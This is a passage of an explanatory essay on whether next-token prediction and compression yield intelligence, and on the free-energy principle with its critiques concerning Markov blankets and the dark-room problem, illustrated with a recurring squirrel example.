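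A method called arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a compressed file. Take the mornings at the squirrel's feeder again. A sender who wants to record them divides the line from 0 to 1 in proportion to the four probabilities. Nothing gets the stretch from 0 to 0.5, another squirrel 0.5 to 0.75, rain 0.75 to 0.875, and a hawk the rest. After each morning the sender keeps only the stretch for what happened and divides it again in the same proportions. Three mornings might go like this:

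| Morning | Interval kept | Width | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 to 0.5 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| another squirrel | 0.25 to 0.375 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| hawk | 0.359375 to 0.375 | 1/64 | 6 bits |

The sender then transmits the digits 010111. Every binary fraction that begins 0.010111 lies in the final interval, so a receiver with the same model can divide the line the same way and read off the three mornings.

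Each binary digit halves the range of possible numbers, so picking out an interval of width $w$ takes about $-\log_2 w$ digits. The width is the product of the probabilities, so $-\log_2 w$ equals the total surprise. If the ends of the interval don't fall on binary fractions, the code needs an extra bit or two, once for the whole message.

A model's KL divergence therefore adds length to the file. Over eight typical mornings, the cruder model from earlier would need 16 digits and this one only 14. A language model can compress text in the same way, but it changes the proportions at every step to suit what it has just read. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) concludes that the size of the file then depends almost entirely on how good the model's predictions are.

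The conversion also works in reverse. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) turns any compressor into a predictor by giving each possible next symbol a probability of $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of bits the symbol adds to the compressed file.

### Why prediction might be enough

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes most current AI methods as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data.

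A model can lower its loss a good deal by learning simple statistics about which words go together, but lowering it further requires knowledge. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel that names the murderer on its last page. The name carries 3.3 bits of surprise for a reader who has no idea which of ten suspects did it, and almost none for a reader who has solved the case.

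The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more intelligence than its author had. (GPTs are OpenAI's series of language models.) Someone who writes down the product of two primes, followed by the primes, only has to multiply. A predictor sees the product first and has to factor it, and guessing a ten-digit factor could add about 33 bits to its prediction loss. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, it has to predict how an experiment turned out, which the scientists themselves may not have been able to do. Predicting a person's mistakes is also harder than making them, because the predictor has to know the person well enough to tell which mistake comes next.

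Yudkowsky concludes that the prediction task is harder than being a human. Some readers objected that this compares a task with a level of ability, since more intelligent people are also better at the things humans try to do. The objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that human ability isn't enough to do the prediction task perfectly. That claim is all Yudkowsky needs to show that the training objective keeps favouring improvement beyond the human level.

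But that doesn't show that training will achieve this. Yudkowsky grants that GPT won't factor large numbers. The essay also gives the example of a cryptographic hash, which scrambles a text so thoroughly that partly understanding the method doesn't improve a guess. Training improves a network in small steps that each lower the loss slightly, so it has no obvious path to a skill that lowers the loss only when complete.

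In a 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever described another way a predictor could exceed human-level ability. Someone could ask a good enough predictor what a person of great wisdom and ability would do. No such person has to exist, because the predictor might extrapolate from people who do. Whether this works depends on how the network generalises, because its training data includes no text by that person to score its answer against. In real books, an ordinary novelist made up the words after "the wisest woman in the world replied", so a network with a very low loss would predict what the novelist would write. A better prompt might be the opening of a correct proof, because the rest of the proof must also be correct, whoever writes it.

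### Compressing two datasets together

It isn't obvious why getting better at predicting web pages should help a network with some other task. In a 2023 lecture, Sutskever proposed an explanation, based on compression, of why learning without labelled answers works, and *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) cites it.

Let $C(X)$ be the length of dataset $X$ after compression by a very good compressor, and $C(X, Y)$ the length of $X$ and $Y$ compressed together. The compressor can always treat the two separately, so

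$$C(X, Y) \le C(X) + C(Y) + c$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Any saving beyond that comes from structure that the datasets share. Suppose a shelf of English novels takes 10 million bits and their French translations take 11 million, but the two together take only 15 million. The compressor has saved 6 million bits by using links between the languages, such as which French words usually stand for which English ones.

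Let $X$ be the internet and $Y$ the task that someone cares about. A compressor that failed to use something in $X$ that helps predict $Y$ would produce a longer file than necessary. The best possible compressor therefore uses everything in $X$ that helps predict $Y$, without anyone specifying which parts are relevant.

The best possible compressor would find the shortest program that produces the data, which no computer can do in general. Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that averages over all computable predictors, is also uncomputable. Sutskever treats training a neural network as a practical search over programs, where each setting of the network's weights is one program. The analogy is reasonable, but the guarantee applies only to the ideal compressor, and how much of the shared structure a real network finds is an empirical question.

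### What happens as loss falls

Delétang and colleagues tested whether a network that had learned mostly from text could compress anything else. They used Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind with 70 billion parameters, and gave it a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale patches of photographs and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. It reduced Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. It reduced the photographs to 48.0% and the speech to 21.0%, whereas the specialised formats PNG and FLAC managed 58.5% and 30.3%. (The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla even better figures, 43.4% and 16.4%.)

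A small network trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the photographs when used to compress them, so Chinchilla had gained something more general from its wider training. But neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, as do successive moments of sound. Chinchilla's result is therefore good evidence that it adapts quickly to new patterns, but much weaker evidence that it understands photographs.

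These figures also leave out the model, which the receiver needs to decompress the file. Chinchilla takes up about 140 gigabytes, so a file that included it would be about 140 times the size of the original gigabyte. The model's size becomes negligible only when the same model compresses an enormous amount of data.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared compression with ability across 31 language models from several organisations. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. Counting per character allowed them to compare models that divide text into different tokens. They also tested the models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Average scores rose almost linearly as the number of bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.93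 overall and about −0.95 within each area.

This is a striking result for models of such different designs, but it has limits. The relationship was much weaker when the text didn't match the skill, for example when the researchers compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages. They left three models out of the mathematics correlation because those models seemed to have been trained on the benchmark questions. For MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge, they counted the option to which each model gave the highest probability as its answer, so that benchmark was already partly a test of prediction. They studied only base models, on short texts.

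OpenAI's own record covers a longer period and much stronger models. It gives the loss of 13 base models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) relays figures from Pachocki of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are averages per token in natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

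In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. One possible, fairly mundane explanation comes from the LessWrong user gw (2026), who suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. The sample of code is also small, and the figures may not account for a change in how the models divide text into tokens, a concern raised in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

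Years when loss fell slowly matter more for the claim that prediction is enough, because they show whether capability can rise without much better prediction. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the later systems could do far more. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Their base losses were about the same, but o3 had a capability score of 149 to GPT-4o's 127, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), writing for OpenAI's rival Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the general point that a base model's loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

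Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much open-weight reasoning models improve without any fall in loss. Among models whose base models were equally good at prediction, scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of all open-weight reasoning models (plausible range 35% to 75%). On that estimate, about half of the progress would have continued if base models had stopped getting better at prediction.

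Loss can also improve faster than measured ability. OpenAI's loss began falling faster in 2026, but two capability indices show no matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. This is plausible because a model can work through a hard problem over thousands of tokens, while the loss measures how well it predicts each token directly.

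Defenders can reply that reinforcement learning only brings out what a model has already learned from prediction. Raschka takes roughly this view, arguing that the first stage of training gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model access it. The mathematical results fit that account, since they came only after the loss had fallen well below GPT-4's. But this claim is weaker than the original one, because prediction would supply most of the intelligence and a second objective would still be needed to make it usable.

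Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky as saying, about OpenAI's graph, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Loss and ability are strongly correlated, but no theory yet predicts a model's abilities from its loss.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong law

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a network with low loss has learned the right model of the world. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this inference in a setting where they knew the right model. They simulated the orbits of planets in ten million solar systems and trained a network to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems outside its training data.

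They then gave the network some further training on a new task, which was to work out the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law,

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the Sun and $r$ is the distance between them. A network that already used Newtonian mechanics to predict orbits should need only a few examples to learn this. Vafa and colleagues supplied 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, and the network's predictions of the rest were poor.

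They repeated the test on a larger scale, using a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for the network's answers in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. The program found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

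A network can predict orbits this well without learning Newton's law of gravitation, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton was born. Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Anyone who has seen enough of an orbit can use these rules to predict the rest. Newton's law explains why the rules hold, but the rules already give the next position almost exactly, so learning the law hardly lowers the loss. Two models that make the same predictions on the training data have the same loss, so minimising the loss doesn't select between them.

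The force test is somewhat unfair to the network. A planet's acceleration is $GM/r^2$, where $G$ is a constant, $M$ is the Sun's mass and $r$ is the planet's distance from the Sun. The planet's own mass cancels out, so its path contains almost no information about that mass, even though the force depends on it. This might excuse a network that got the size of the force wrong, but not a formula that leaves out distance or a different formula for each sample.

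Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and each network's top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time or more. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong. But the board it produced frequently had the same legal moves as the real one, so the network had kept enough information about the board to work out the next move. The networks that relied less on the true board did worse when they had to learn something new about it, such as which player had more discs.

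### The defenders' reply

A defender can say that Kepler's rules should be enough in a world containing only orbits. Human writing also describes falling apples, tides, pendulums and rockets, and one law of gravity helps to predict all of them. As in Sutskever's argument about joint compression, the more varied the data, the more a shared explanation helps compression and the fewer shortcuts work everywhere.

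The reply is strong, but it assumes a preference for short explanations that isn't part of the loss. The full size of a compressed file is the bits that describe the model plus the bits that describe the data given the model. One law takes fewer bits to describe than five formulas, so minimising the full size would favour the law. Next-token training minimises only the bits that describe the data given the model. If a network has room for five formulas that predict as well as the law, replacing them with the law doesn't lower the loss.

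Delétang and colleagues describe a compression method in which the sender and the receiver each train the same network as the data arrive. The sender transmits only the training program and the data encoded using the network's predictions, not the finished model. A network that finds a general law early predicts all the later data better, so it produces a shorter file than one that learns each case separately. This way of counting helps the defenders because it treats fast learning as compression, although it doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find the law.

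The design of the network matters too. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines the orbit failure in terms of *inductive biases*, the kinds of pattern a network tends to learn when several fit the data. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data after its designers had built in his laws of motion. People still had to supply part of the physics, much as Roitblat said they supplied part of the solution in AlphaZero.

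*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defends the link between compression and understanding against a simpler objection, that a program can make a .zip file without understanding anything. It answers that all compression depends on some structure, and the question is which structure it uses. A .zip program uses structure in the text, such as repeated strings of characters, while an astronomer's compression uses structure in the sky. On this view the orbit network understands something, but we can't tell what from a short file alone.

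### Rare tokens that matter

Even with the right kind of data, training may put little pressure on a network to learn something important, because the loss is an average over tokens. Suppose the detective novel has 100,000 tokens. Solving the murder lowers the loss on one of them by 3.3 bits, which lowers the average by 0.000033 bits. OpenAI's loss was falling by about 0.032 bits a year before 2026, nearly a thousand times as much. A network could get the same reduction as solving the murder by improving its predictions of 3,300 commas by 0.001 bits each.

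A reader cares far more about who the murderer is than where the commas go, and a patient cares whether a leaflet says to take the pills with or without alcohol. The logarithm in the loss penalises a confident mistake heavily, but if the decisive token is rare enough, even a surprise of 40 bits barely changes the average. This is one reason why, as Raschka notes, the loss doesn't measure success at tasks.

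Defenders expect the problem to shrink as training goes on. A network learns to predict easy tokens such as commas early, so later reductions in loss must come from harder ones. Small reductions can then make a large difference. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model gives each correct step a probability of 0.99. It has a 37% chance of producing the whole proof. Raising the probability to 0.999 lowers the loss by only about 0.009 nats per step but raises the chance of success to 90%.

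Reinforcement learning offers a more direct solution. A reward for naming the right murderer depends only on that name, however well the model predicts the other 99,999 tokens. This may partly explain why o3 could do so much more than GPT-4o with about the same base loss.

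## Free energy as a bound on surprise

A language model can compute its surprise directly. This is harder for an animal, because what it sees depends on causes it can't observe, so the probability of any sight is a sum over everything that might have produced it. *Variational free energy* is never smaller than the surprise, and an animal or a computer can calculate it without that sum, using its current estimate of the causes.

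### A frog or an apple

Suppose a squirrel sees a green lump in the grass. Nine in ten such lumps are apples and the rest are frogs. The lump then jumps. A frog would do this with probability 0.8, and an apple, moved by the wind, with probability 0.01. These numbers define a *generative model*, a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and the observations they produce. In this model, the probability of "frog and jump" is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability of "apple and jump" is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.

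A jump therefore has a probability of 0.089 and a surprise of −ln 0.089, or 2.419 nats (the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lump is a frog is now 0.08/0.089, or about 0.90. This is the *exact posterior*, the belief the squirrel should hold after seeing the jump.

The squirrel may hold some other belief, $q$. Its free energy compares that belief with the generative model:

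$$F(q) = \sum_c q(c) \ln \frac{q(c)}{p(c, x)}$$

where $c$ is the cause and $x$ is the observation. Since $p(c, x) = p(c \mid x)\,p(x)$ and the values of $q$ add up to 1, the $p(x)$ part comes out of the sum:

$$F(q) = -\ln p(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c) \,\|\, p(c \mid x)\big).$$

Free energy is therefore surprise plus the KL divergence from the squirrel's belief to the exact posterior. A KL divergence is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise, and the two are equal only when the belief matches the posterior.

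Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, also divide the same quantity into inaccuracy and complexity:

$$F(q) = -\sum_c q(c) \ln p(x \mid c) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c) \,\|\, p(c)\big).$$

Inaccuracy is the average of how surprising the jump would be under each possible cause, weighted by how likely the squirrel thinks it is that the lump is that cause. Complexity is how far the squirrel's belief has moved from its prior.

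| Belief that it's a frog | Inaccuracy | Complexity | Free energy | Excess over surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (the prior) | 4.167 | 0 | 4.167 | 1.748 |
| 0.50 | 2.414 | 0.511 | 2.925 | 0.506 |
| 0.90 (the exact posterior) | 0.666 | 1.753 | 2.419 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.223 | 2.303 | 2.526 | 0.107 |

Being certain of the frog explains the jump best, but it adds more complexity than it saves in inaccuracy.

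The bound saves no work when there are only two causes, but a scene with 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion combinations of causes. A common shortcut, the mean-field approximation, gives each feature a separate probability, so the belief consists of 30 numbers. An algorithm adjusts these numbers until free energy stops falling. The result usually isn't the exact posterior, so free energy remains above surprise.

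Adjusting the belief can reduce only the amount by which free energy exceeds surprise. The surprise of seeing the lump jump is fixed, because the jump has already happened. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) notes that this changes once an agent can act. The agent can then influence what it observes, as when a squirrel sees fewer frogs by staying in its tree.

The name "free energy" comes from the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who defined the free energy of a physical system as its energy minus its temperature times its entropy. Variational free energy has the same form, an expected energy minus an entropy. Helmholtz also thought of perception as inference but, as Gottwald and Braun note, never connected the two ideas. Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues connected them in 1995 with a neural network they named the Helmholtz machine.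 In machine learning, variational free energy with its sign reversed is called the *evidence lower bound*.

### Why a thing that persists looks unsurprised

The neuroscientist Karl Friston based a claim about life on this statistical tool. *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (2022) sets out his argument, drawing largely on papers from 2010. A living thing has to keep its body within certain limits, which means its states must have low entropy, or low average surprise. It can't compute surprise directly, so it minimises free energy instead.

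Later versions of this *free-energy principle* apply to more than living things but specify less about what those things do. Friston and two colleagues state it for any "thing" that settles into a steady state away from thermal equilibrium, and say that such a thing "can be construed as performing an elemental sort of Bayesian inference". This is a descriptive objective, in the sense used earlier.

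The mathematics starts from a system whose state $y$ drifts and is also knocked about by random noise. Over a long period, the system spends more time in some states than in others, which gives a steady-state distribution $p(y)$. The drift then takes the form

$$f(y) = (Q - \Gamma)\,\nabla\big(-\ln p(y)\big)$$

where $\nabla$ is the direction in which surprise rises fastest. The $\Gamma$ term pushes the system towards less surprising states and so counteracts the noise. The $Q$ term, or *solenoidal flow*, moves it around among equally surprising states, like a marble circling the inside of a bowl.

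If an animal's body temperature follows a bell curve centred on 37°C with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, then 38°C is 2 nats more surprising than 37°C, and 39°C is 8 nats more surprising than 37°C. Whatever pulls its temperature back towards 37°C also lowers its surprise. But the same equation could describe a room with a thermostat. In this argument, the generative model is the steady-state distribution itself, so "the animal expects to be at 37°C" adds nothing to "the animal is usually at about 37°C". This is close to saying that a bottle cap perfectly maximises being a bottle cap, and it has led critics to charge that nothing could count against the principle.

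### Active inference and predictive coding

People also often use "the free-energy principle" for two more specific ideas. One is active inference, a way of modelling behaviour. A researcher writes down a generative model for an agent, including its goal distribution, and works out what the agent would do if it minimised free energy. For planning, most versions use expected free energy, which also favours gathering information. This offers a reply to the objection that an agent avoiding surprise would sit in a dark room. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists models of eye movements, reading, addiction and playing the video game Doom.

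The other is *predictive coding*, a proposal about how the brain works. Higher areas of the cortex send predictions to lower areas, which send back errors. If all the distributions are bell curves, lowering free energy means lowering the squared errors, each weighted by how reliable its source is. Suppose the squirrel expects a branch to be 3 metres away, but the signal from its eyes indicates 2 metres. If the two sources are equally reliable, the best estimate is 2.5 metres. If the signal from the eyes has four times the weight, the best estimate is 2.2 metres.

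Evidence for one of these ideas needn't support the others. Brains might use predictive coding even if the free-energy principle is false, and the principle could be true of creatures that have no cortex. Da Costa and colleagues similarly distinguish the principle, which they derive from assumptions about living systems, from a "process theory", a hypothesis about what brains do. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) builds active inference without the principle, using a single KL divergence for both perception and action.

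The free energy principle matters to predictive coding and active inference because it is supposed to explain why an organism should minimise free energy. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues think that these theories get much of their intellectual and rhetorical support from the principle. The principle's mathematics was unfinished for a long time. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis by a former student of Friston's, says that before the thesis work began, the principle was "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous foundations.

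### Whether a boundary makes a Markov blanket

To get from persistence to inference, Friston needs a division between a thing and its surroundings, and uses a *Markov blanket* for this. Divide the world into internal states $\mu$ (the squirrel's brain), external states $\eta$ (the hawk and the trees), and blanket states $b$ between them. The blanket consists of sensory states, such as those of the eyes, and active states, such as those of the muscles. It is a Markov blanket if

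$$p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\,p(\eta \mid b).$$

Someone who knows the state of the eyes and muscles can learn nothing more about the hawk from the state of the brain, or about the brain from the hawk. Da Costa and colleagues give human skin as an example.

In his 2013 version of the argument, Friston assumed that a Markov blanket exists wherever the brain and the world influence each other only through the senses and muscles. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, disproved this with a system of four variables, one each for the internal, external, sensory and active states. The internal and external variables did not directly influence each other, but they remained correlated when the sensory and active variables were held fixed.

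After a squirrel buries a nut and looks away, its brain still carries information about where the nut is, but the current state of its eyes and muscles doesn't. Someone who knew that state completely could still learn the nut's location from the brain, so the eyes and muscles don't form a Markov blanket between the brain and the nut, even though all the brain's information about the nut came through them. An exact blanket of this kind would rule out most useful memories.

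In their reply to the first draft of the critique, Friston, Da Costa and Parr write that of its observations "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They accept that limited influence doesn't guarantee a Markov blanket, and say the principle applies only where both are present. They call much of the critique "completely understandable" because earlier papers hadn't made this explicit. They then identify a class of systems with both properties, in which no solenoidal flow links the brain and muscles to the senses and the outside world.

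This leaves open how many real systems belong to that class. Aguilera and colleagues studied the simplest suitable systems, those with linear equations and weak influences between the parts, and found exact blankets only for special combinations of values. They also tested a stricter condition on solenoidal flow, from an earlier version of the theory. Systems met it only if the direct links from eyes to brain and from muscles to world disappeared and the remaining links between the parts were equally strong in both directions. Biehl and colleagues reached a similar result by a different route. Under these restrictions, the four parts interact in a chain, from the world to the senses, then the muscles, then the brain. The senses connect to the brain only through the muscles, so the label "senses" is hard to justify.

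Friston and colleagues think a chain may describe simple cell-like systems. Their more general form keeps the direct links, but Aguilera and colleagues reply that nobody has clearly shown how it leads to minimising free energy.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that blankets aren't guaranteed but question whether they are rare. They derive exact conditions for a blanket and argue that large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours are likely to meet them. Roughly, an external state and an internal state must never be linked to the same sensory state. If each is linked to three sensory states at random, the chance that they share none is 29% with ten sensory states and 99% with a thousand. But an exact blanket requires this of every pair, and with a thousand states of each kind, about 9,000 of the million pairs would still share a sensory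 state. Real links aren't random, and Heins and Da Costa leave checking realistic models to later work.

In "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a philosophical objection that would remain even if blankets were common. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets to help statisticians work out which variables they can ignore. Where the blanket lies depends on which variables are in the statistician's model, so the same squirrel could have a blanket around its brain, one neuron or its whole body. Friston and colleagues use the term for the real boundary between an organism and its environment. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets", and argue that mathematics alone can't turn one into the other.

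Friston, Da Costa and Parr had already written that they define a "thing" by stipulation as whatever has a Markov blanket. That definition is legitimate, but it does not establish whether a squirrel has a Markov blanket, and someone applying the principle to squirrels needs to know that.

### From a blanket to a belief

Even if a system has a Markov blanket, Friston still has to show that its internal states encode beliefs about what is outside it. The 2013 paper asserted that there is always some belief $q$, determined by the internal state alone, for which the internal and active states move as if to lower free energy. Biehl and colleagues prove that in some systems with a blanket no such belief exists. If $q$ may also depend on the sensory and active states, the assertion becomes trivial, because one can then define $q$ as the exact posterior.

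They also found a gap in the reasoning about the KL term. The original argument inferred that this term is zero from the claim that it doesn't change as the internal and active states move, but a constant term need not be zero. A squirrel that is still 95% sure of the apple after it jumps has a free energy about 2 nats above its surprise. If the excess were 2 nats whatever happened, lowering free energy would be the same as lowering surprise, even though the squirrel's beliefs would be badly wrong the whole time.

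Friston and colleagues accept that the excess can be any size and that nothing guarantees it will stay constant. They reply that its size doesn't matter, because adding a constant to free energy doesn't change how the system moves. That is true of the movement, but the original claim was about beliefs, and a large KL divergence means that the beliefs are poor. They also offer two interpretations of the system. In one, it performs exact inference, but nobody can say how its internal states encode the result. In the other, it roughly follows an approximate method of inference. They write that the principle doesn't claim that a thing settling into a steady state minimises variational free energy, only that this process can always be read as approximating inference. This claim is much weaker than the earlier one that living things *must* minimise expected surprise.

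Newer versions of the argument assign the belief to the average or most likely internal state for a given state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues say their disproof doesn't apply to these versions, but they point out that this average depends only on the senses and muscles, so it isn't clear why the belief should be attributed to the brain. Friston and colleagues see nothing unusual in averaging, since neuroscientists routinely average the brain's electrical responses over many repetitions of a stimulus.

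However, averaging can hide what a system does. Suppose the squirrel's eyes and muscles are in exactly the same state on a hundred occasions, and the hawk is approaching on half of them and leaving on the other half. The hawk's average movement is zero, although it was moving every time. Aguilera and colleagues show that the same problem arises in the derivation of the principle, which links free energy to the average movement for a given state of the blanket and so discards the system's history. In the weakly coupled systems they studied, this average matched the change in the most likely external state only when there was no noise and the agent watched the world without affecting it. In one example with two variables, the average movement pointed away from the resting point that the system was spiralling towards. They compare this with evolution, where knowing that a population's behaviour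 maximises fitness on average is little help in predicting what one animal will do next.

Two replies defend the principle without disputing most of the algebra. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, argue that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret the minima of surprise and free energy, but say the discussion started by the critique has greatly improved their understanding of what the principle covers. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, calls the derivations largely correct and accepts that the usual formulation doesn't suit some simple systems. He conjectures that a formulation based on whole trajectories instead of momentary states would hold much more widely. Such a formulation would suit the squirrel with the buried nut, because the history of its eyes and muscles includes the burying. Aguilera and colleagues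 expect more complex systems to fit the principle even less well, but they didn't test any, so their results don't settle what happens in an animal.

None of this counts against active inference as a way of building models. Biehl and colleagues say that their objections don't affect work that simply assumes an agent minimises free energy. The critiques do remove one reason for that assumption, the claim that anything that persists must minimise free energy. Without that claim, an active-inference model of squirrels has to be justified by how well it predicts their behaviour.

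### Free energy and next-token training

A language model in training and an agent that minimises free energy both lower their average surprise. Kenny suggests that an organism learns the sensory consequences of its behaviour much as a language model learns to predict text one word at a time. Training the language model doesn't require the free-energy bound, because the model computes the probability of each token directly.

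Next-token training gives a language model no way to lower its surprise by acting, and no range of states it must stay within. On Kenny's account, an organism's predictions depend on its history, as a language model's do, but also on the requirement that its future sensations be typical of the steady state that keeps it alive. A model trained on stories in which squirrels freeze to death will lower its loss by learning to predict the freezing. A squirrel's model must keep assigning a low probability to freezing, however cold the night, so that the squirrel looks for shelter.

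## The dark-room problem and a worked comparison of the objectives

The *dark-room problem* for the free-energy principle and for predictive processing is that if animals acted only to reduce surprise, they should all look for somewhere dark and silent and stay there. A squirrel that shelters from the cold lowers its surprise, but it could apparently lower it further by staying in a dark, silent box, where nothing changes and it would soon predict everything it saw and heard. Instead, animals play and explore, and most people would find a few days in an empty room unbearable.

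Hunger doesn't obviously solve the dark-room problem, because the squirrel in the box gets hungry predictably. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) quotes the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagined lying in such a room and predicting his own hunger: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". The difficulty is to explain why an animal that only minimises surprise would leave.

### What the squirrel expects

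*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, answers that a dark room has low entropy because the sensations in it hardly vary, but that the principle concerns average surprise under the agent's own model. For the squirrel from earlier, being hungry has a surprise of 4 bits. After a day in the box it is always hungry, so its observations have zero entropy, but each one still has a surprise of 4 bits.

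On this view, a dark room suits only creatures whose models predict darkness, such as some cave-dwelling animals. Creatures that predict "rich stimulating environments" will find the room surprising and leave. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* extends this answer to the body, suggesting that natural selection could build in prior beliefs such as an aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar.

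Christopher Thornton, the information theorist, thinks this makes the principle too accommodating. If an agent may expect anything, "agents reduce surprise" is true by definition. If it has no expectations beyond the frequencies of its raw sensations, the principle predicts that it will stay in the dark room. Thornton imagines four camera robots filming a football match. All of them minimise surprise and see a pink blob, but their expectations differ. One expects solid objects, so it moves about to sharpen the blob's outline and crashes into a barrier. Another expects images to consist of blobs and does nothing. A third expects texture everywhere and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

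Friston replies that evolution, or a sensible designer, would keep the robot with the lowest average free energy. But a robot that expected blackness and left its lens cap on would have no surprise. A designer would scrap it because it films nothing, and natural selection would remove the equivalent animal because it starves. Survival seems to select the model, and low surprise seems to be a result. Friston treats survival and low free energy as the same thing, since on this account whatever keeps its free energy low for longer exists for longer. Friston, Thornton and Clark compare this with the circular claim that animals exist because they are fit and are fit because they exist, and Friston calls the tautology deliberate. That is a reasonable defence of the principle as a description, but the principle doesn't specify what a particular squirrel expects, and the answer to the dark-room problem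 depends entirely on that.

### Expectations that do the work of desires

Sun and Firestone accept that a prediction such as "I don't linger in dark rooms" would make the agent leave. They object that the same move could explain any behaviour. One could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that "reinforcement" then explains nothing, because the term could be applied to any behaviour.

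They also find a gap in the mechanism. On the usual account, people drink when thirsty because they want to stop being thirsty and believe that water will help. Predictive processing replaces that belief and desire with a prediction that one is drinking, which drinking makes true. But someone who predicts drinking and isn't drinking could also remove the error by dropping the prediction, which is usually easier than finding water. If evidence can't change the prediction, it is hard to see how anyone manages to fast, or to refuse water that might be unsafe.

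Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that predictions differ in precision, which is how heavily they count against conflicting evidence. Some predictions about the body are innate and very precise. Others gain precision through habit, or when people adopt the goals of parents and peers. The predictions have no fixed ranking, so a learned one can outweigh an innate one, as it does in a hunger striker.

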